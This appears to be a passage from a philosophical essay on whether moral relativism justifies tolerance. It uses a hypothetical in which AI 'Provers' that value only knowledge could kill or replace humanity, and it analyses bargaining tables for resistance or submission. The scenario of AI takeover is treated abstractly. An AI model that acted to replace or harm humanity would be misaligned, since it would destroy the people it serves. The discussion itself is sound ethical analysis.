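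### From "no standard is correct" to "live and let live"

Applied to the variant of the running case, the argument for tolerance goes like this:

1. No moral standard is absolutely correct.
2. So "right" can only mean right by the standard of some society.
3. It is right by the standard of the Provers' society to kill the last humans.
4. It is wrong to condemn or oppose anyone for doing what is right by their own society's standard.
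5. So it is wrong for humans to condemn or oppose the Provers.

Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, calls the conclusion normative relativism, the doctrine that it is morally wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. (Harman's normative moral relativism is a different thesis.)

Edward Westermarck offered a cautious precursor to the argument in 1932, when he suggested that people who learned that morality has no absolute standard might become both more tolerant and more critical in their judgments. As Ressler (2008) recounts in *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited*, W. T. Stace replied in 1937 that such people would have to tolerate widow-burning, human sacrifice and slavery. William Swabey thought this unfair because Westermarck wanted people to examine their moral judgments and keep the sincere ones, not tolerate everything.

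Anthropologists gave the argument its best-known political use. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, Melville Herskovits wrote the association's first statement on human rights in 1947. He was responding to a worldwide survey that UNESCO conducted for the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. He criticized the idea of universal individual rights and asked the commission to respect differences between cultures. Herskovits thus treated values as belonging to particular cultures but asked everyone to respect those cultures, a demand similar to the one in premise 4.

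### Williams's refutation

Bernard Williams, in the chapter *Interlude* of his 1972 book *Morality*, calls this view "the anthropologist's heresy". He also attributes it to some liberal colonial officials, notably British administrators in West Africa, and allows that it may have done some good there. But he thinks it is plainly inconsistent. Its defenders say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", but when they go on to say that it is wrong for people in one society to interfere with the values of another, they use "wrong" in a sense that is not relative to any society.

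Williams explains how people come to overlook this. They start by saying that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti, a people of what is now Ghana. They take this to mean that it was right among the Ashanti, and then that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, so outsiders had no business interfering. Only the first claim is relative. In the same way, someone might slide from "killing humans is right for the Provers" to "killing humans is right when the Provers do it".

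If "wrong" in premise 4 means absolutely wrong, the premise conflicts with premise 2, an inconsistency that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists among the standard charges against relativists. If "wrong" means wrong by a particular standard, the premise is true by some standards and false by others, and the conclusion applies only to people whose standard includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a relativist could hold that tolerance is the only absolute moral truth, but the relativist would then need an independent reason for the exception.

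The relativists Williams had in mind also understood "right for a society" to mean roughly "useful for keeping that society going". On this reading, they could tell Ada at most that leaving the Provers alone is useful for human society, but in the variant it is fatal. Williams adds that it is hard to say what keeps a society going. If we identify a society partly by its values, it trivially needs those values to survive. He remarks that some Welsh nationalists give the impression that forgetting Welsh would literally kill the Welsh. Similarly, if love of theorems defines the Provers' society, persuading them to care about human life would end that society even though every Prover would still be running.

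More fundamentally, Williams argues that societies can disagree about how to treat other moral outlooks, and that no principle for dealing with outsiders follows from their disagreement. He thinks it would be absurd to call the horror Cortez's men felt at the Aztec temples of sacrifice merely parochial, since it showed that they saw the people there as men and not as wild animals. And if the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico, it would not follow that they had to stand by. A burglar who finds the homeowner trying to murder somebody may intervene even though he is trespassing. The burglar example is also a reason to doubt that humans forfeited their right to object by building the Provers.

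Thomas Bennigson, whom Ressler discusses, thinks the popular argument should be taken more seriously. He distinguishes relativists who judge an act by the agent's standard from those who judge it by the standard of whoever is appraising it. If the agent's standard counts, as in the view Kagan discusses, then the Provers do nothing wrong in killing the last humans, and Ada has to accept that. Tolerance seems to follow if we add the plausible principle that nobody may interfere with people who do nothing wrong.

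However, resisting would be Ada's own act, so on this view her standard determines whether she may resist. Many human standards let us stop people who are doing nothing wrong, such as a sleepwalker who is about to drive a car. Bennigson's principle would bind Ada only if her standard contained it.

### Observers and participants

Geoffrey Harrison reached a similar result in 1976 with a different argument, which Ressler sets out and extends. Harrison's main example is a doctor who must decide whether to give a child a blood transfusion that the parents oppose on religious grounds. Harrison argues that the question of who has the right to decide is part of the question of what to do, rather than one to settle first, because deferring to the parents is one of the things the doctor could do. Likewise, if Ada leaves humanity's fate to the Provers because no standard is absolutely correct, she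 has made a moral decision herself.

Harrison distinguishes observers of moral systems from participants in them. Relativism is a theory about moral systems, and observers can assess it without taking sides. Only a participant can recommend or practise tolerance, because doing so means using a moral system. A historian can therefore report that humans and Provers have different standards and that neither is absolutely correct. If she adds that humans should leave the Provers alone, she is speaking as a participant.

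He thinks people miss this step because the claim that one moral system is "as good as" another is ambiguous. An observer could mean that the two systems are equally consistent, or equally well supported by the facts, which implies nothing about how to treat anybody. A participant would mean that they are equally good morally, but she cannot accept this while holding her own standard, because adopting a morality means rejecting at least some parts of any morality that conflicts with it. Ada can accept that the standard of knowledge is as coherent as hers, but not that it is morally as good.

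Harrison assumes that facts alone never imply values, and he admits that he does not argue for this. Ressler therefore supposes that they can, and that people who recognize rival moral systems as equals must reflect this in how they act, though they can choose how. Someone who welcomes the equality will treat all the systems as good, and so be tolerant. Someone who dislikes it may conclude that all of them are bad, including her own, and become apathetic or contemptuous. Someone who takes it as a neutral fact may compete, as athletes do who respect their opponents and try to crush them.

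The comparison with sport suits Ada's rivalry with other humans better than her conflict with the Provers. Ressler notes that no single match settles anything, because another season always follows. But if the Provers win in the variant, no humans will be left to compete again.

### Resisting, bargaining and welcoming

Suppose the Provers already exist and want the resources humans live on, but are not yet much stronger than we are. The resources would support humanity for 1,000 years or yield 100 million theorems. If the two sides divide them, each benefits in proportion to its share. If they fight, the fighting destroys a fifth of the resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest.

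| What humans do | Average years of human survival | Average number of theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | 400 | 40 million |
| Agree to split the resources equally | 500 | 50 million |
| Welcome the Provers and give them everything | 0 | 100 million |

If Ada judges by how long humanity would survive on average, she should bargain unless the humans' chance of winning rises above 62.5%. She should then resist, because fighting would give humanity more than 500 years on average. A human who judges by knowledge should welcome the Provers. A neighbour whose standard forbids deals with anyone who threatens to kill innocent people should resist whatever the odds, and someone who puts tolerance above everything else should stand aside. All of these people could be relativists without contradicting themselves.

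Accepting R does not determine what to do either. Ada and the neighbour may both think the replacement is bad, yet one bargains and the other fights. The person who stands aside may agree with them about R but think opposing the Provers would be worse.

Relativism does not justify hostility any more than it justifies tolerance. Even if nothing is absolutely wrong, a relativist is not entitled to conclude that humans may do whatever they like to the Provers, because that "may" is as absolute as the "wrong" in premise 4. Tilley and Gordon Graham both cite Mussolini as an intolerant relativist, but his example shows only that a person can combine relativism with intolerance, not that one follows from the other. In the basic case, the Provers attack nobody. If Ada's standard forbids destroying minds that threaten no one, she has to leave those Provers running, and learning that her standard is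 not absolutely correct does not exempt her from it.

### Justifying ourselves to the Provers

A relativist can argue for tolerance by adding an explicit moral premise. In 1984 Wong proposed the justification principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. Roughly, we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. This is already a principle of tolerance, but Wong argues that it protects more people if relativism is true. Suppose that our society has a right to free speech, while another restricts its press for the good of the community. If each society's values justify its own policy, we can't offer a reason for change that the other society would have to accept, so we should not interfere.

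Wong took the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist, and someone who gives up Kant's view of morality may no longer have a reason to accept it. Wong thinks there may be other grounds for it, but the argument would still apply only to people who accept the principle. An absolutist who accepted it and doubted that he could convince every rational opponent could reach the same conclusion, so the case for tolerance may rest mainly on the principle rather than on relativism.

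It is also unclear how much weight to give the justification principle. Harman describes an opponent of abortion who believes abortion is murder but thinks we should tolerate it. Course notes from Pomona College object that it is hard to see how anyone could think the principle outweighs murder. Ada faces the same difficulty in the variant, where she would be tolerating killings.

The principle also gives strange results when only one side accepts it. Ada's reasons for stopping the Provers all concern human lives, which a rational, well-informed Prover would not care about, so the principle seems to forbid her to interfere. But killing people is interference too, and the Provers could not justify it to their victims, so they would have to leave humans alone if they accepted the principle. If only humans accept it, they give up stopping the Provers and get no protection in return.

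Ada could amend the principle so that nobody owes a justification to those who are unjustifiably interfering with others. Humans could then defend themselves. The amended principle would still protect Provers who kept to themselves, however strange their ends. But it would not protect humans from stronger beings unless those beings accepted it.

Provers do not exist in 2026, so Ada needs to justify a ban only to the engineers who might build them. She can probably justify it to those who want humanity to survive. She may be unable to justify it to Faggella if he would still believe in succession with full information and after careful thought. But he could not justify to her replacing humanity either, and his project would affect her far more than a ban would affect him.

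Wong later defended a broader value, which he calls accommodation. He argues that because some serious moral disagreements are inevitable, any adequate morality will include a commitment to live peacefully and without coercion with people who disagree, to learn from them, and to compromise with them. He bases this on his view that morality serves to promote cooperation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this part of his theory is not relativist. His argument gives Ada a good reason to maintain peaceful relations with other humans who welcome succession, because they have to live together. Provers who gain nothing from cooperating with humans have no such reason to accommodate us.

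### Bargaining when power is unequal

Harman's idea that morality rests on implicit agreements suggests a kind of tolerance that does not depend on respect. Parties with different moral standards can bargain until they reach terms that each has reason to keep. This argument also assumes that both sides would do better with some settlement than with none. The parties don't have to share any ends, so bargaining can extend to beings as alien as the Provers.

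The earlier example shows how the terms depend on power. With even odds, fighting gives humans 400 years on average, so they should refuse any share of the resources below 40%. Fighting gives the Provers 40 million theorems on average, so they will leave humans at most 60%. The table shows how these limits change as humans grow weaker.

| Humans' chance of winning | Resources that fighting would destroy | Least that humans should accept | Most that the Provers would leave them |
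|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0% | None | 0% | 0% |

In this model, the range of possible deals equals the share of resources that fighting would destroy. Humans who have no chance of winning can still get something if they can make a fight destructive. If they can't, the Provers gain nothing from a settlement.

A bargain may also fail to last. Suppose the two sides agree on an equal split while the odds are even, and the Provers then become so strong that humans have only a 10% chance of winning. The Provers would now do better by fighting than by leaving humans half the resources, and nothing in Harman's account would oblige them to keep the agreement.

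The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the objection that an agreement between unequal parties may lack moral authority even while both keep it. The weaker side may have been prudent to accept, but a dissident could reasonably deny that this makes the terms binding. And if all moral authority comes from agreements, relativists must explain why anyone should keep them, which seems to require an earlier agreement to keep agreements. Humans who accepted 8% of the resources to avoid a war might keep the deal and still call it unjust by their own standard.

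### Ways of life that are no option for us

Williams rejected the popular argument for tolerance, but he later defended what he called the relativism of distance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, we are in a "real confrontation" with another outlook if we could adopt it without losing our grip on reality. If we know about the outlook but could not live by it, the confrontation is only "notional". Williams thought ethical appraisal is appropriate only in real confrontations. None of us could now take up the outlook of a medieval samurai, so in his view it would be inappropriate to call it just or unjust.

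The extra premise is that such appraisals are appropriate only for ways of life we could adopt. The encyclopedia's entry questions this, since it is unclear why being unable to live a certain way should stop us from thinking it unjust. Our inability to adopt a past society's outlook does not make its slavery any less bad for the people it enslaved.

For an ordinary human like Ada, the Provers' way of life is even less of an option than the samurai's, because she would have to lose her feelings, her friendships and nearly everything she cares about. If Williams is right, she should not call the Provers' outlook unjust. But withholding that judgment does not require her to tolerate what they do. She could still defend humanity, as people can defend themselves against a storm or a predator. Williams's later appeal to loyalty to our own species would support her in this.

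The samurai can no longer hurt anyone, which complicates the comparison with the Provers. The Provers of the variant could be a notional option for Ada and still be close enough to harm her. Williams's 1972 chapter is about such cases, in which people must decide what to do about a human sacrifice in front of them. The relativism of distance is more plausible for Provers who are far away and leave everyone alone.

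The outlook would also become less distant if people could change into Provers gradually. An upload who had already given up most human feelings might find the last few steps a real option, and could then ask whether she ought to take them. The engineers, by contrast, may be unable to live as Provers do, but they can decide whether such beings will exist. Williams's distinction concerns only ways of life we might adopt, so it gives the engineers no reason to avoid judging what they are about to create.

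### Are relativists more tolerant in practice?

People who accept relativism might be more tolerant even if it gives them no reason to be. Psychologists have looked for such a link, though some of the research often cited on this question is about something else. *The Cognitive and Affective Dimensions of Moral Conviction* (Wright, Cullum and Schwab, 2008) studied how the thoughts and feelings involved in moral conviction contribute to negative responses to other people, measuring both attitudes and behaviour. A person can hold a strong conviction without thinking that it is absolutely correct, so this is at best indirect evidence about relativists.

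Collier-Spruel and colleagues (2019), in *Relativism or tolerance?*, developed a Moral Relativism Scale and a separate Moral Tolerance Scale. They gave them to more than 3,200 people online, in nine samples across three studies, along with measures of 40 other characteristics. Relativism and tolerance overlapped but were distinguishable. Relativists tended to be politically liberal, to care less about moral values and to act on them less. Tolerant people were only slightly more liberal than others, and they strongly endorsed a broad range of liberal and conservative moral values. A person can therefore be tolerant because of her moral commitments, without thinking that they are relative.

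Wright and Pölzler (2021), in *Should morality be abolished?*, tested the claim that moral thinking itself makes people intolerant. In their first study, 159 people on Mechanical Turk considered twelve kinds of behaviour, such as selling children on the internet, helping terminally ill patients to die and getting tattoos, along with three factual statements. They classified each as a personal, social, moral or factual matter, and said who would be right if two people disagreed about it. They also answered questions about tolerance, for example whether they would be friends with someone who disagreed with them, or shun someone who behaved that way.

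Participants were less tolerant about behaviour they classified as moral than about behaviour they classified as social, but only when they thought the moral issue had an objective answer. Otherwise, their tolerance was about the same for both.

Conviction seems to explain much of this. Participants who treated more moral issues as objective also held stronger convictions about them (a correlation of 0.47). Wright and Pölzler fitted a statistical model predicting intolerance from belief in objective morality, strength of conviction and perceived agreement in one's community. Conviction was the strongest predictor, with a standardized coefficient of 0.58, compared with 0.16 for perceived agreement. The coefficient for belief in objectivity was 0.12 and not statistically significant. A relativist with strong convictions may therefore be no more tolerant than an equally convinced objectivist.

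The study does not show what causes what, because the researchers chose the order of influences in the model. The issues also differ in seriousness, so people might be less tolerant about the issues they consider objective simply because those issues involve worse acts. Participants treated the question of selling children as objective in 62% of responses, compared with 18% for helping terminally ill patients to die.

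Tolerance might lead to relativism rather than the other way round. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Onurcan Yilmaz and colleagues that manipulated people's tolerance of other groups and found that greater tolerance made them see morality as less objective. Moss and colleagues suggest that people express relativism partly to signal that they will put up with disagreement. In their first study, 210 Americans read a survey answer by a man called John. In one version, John said that at most one side in a moral disagreement can be correct, and in the other, he said that each side can be correct by its own standards. Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant and empathic, and as a more desirable companion. In a later study, participants rated objectivists as more serious about morality.

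An engineer who tells Ada that it is "all relative" may therefore be offering to stop arguing, which would ease tension but not delay the Provers. *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?* (Zhang, Tong and Peng, 2024) tested another way to ease tension. Across four studies, people who saw moral issues presented as practical problems rather than abstract beliefs were more tolerant of dissenters and less outraged, and did not behave less morally. Ada and the engineers could try this without settling whether morality is relative.

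These studies are about humans' tolerance of other humans, mostly of behaviour that did not threaten the participants. They don't show how people would treat beings that wanted to replace them, or whether an AI system that accepted relativism would tolerate us. In humans, the link between relativism and tolerance seems to depend partly on conviction, which involves feelings the Provers do not have.

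Prinz has argued that if accepting relativism makes people more tolerant, this counts in its favour even if relativism does not justify tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he has to assume tolerance is good. Ada would want to know what people would tolerate. By her standard, being patient with a neighbour who denies R may do no harm, but making people slower to stop the engineers would be a serious drawback of relativism.
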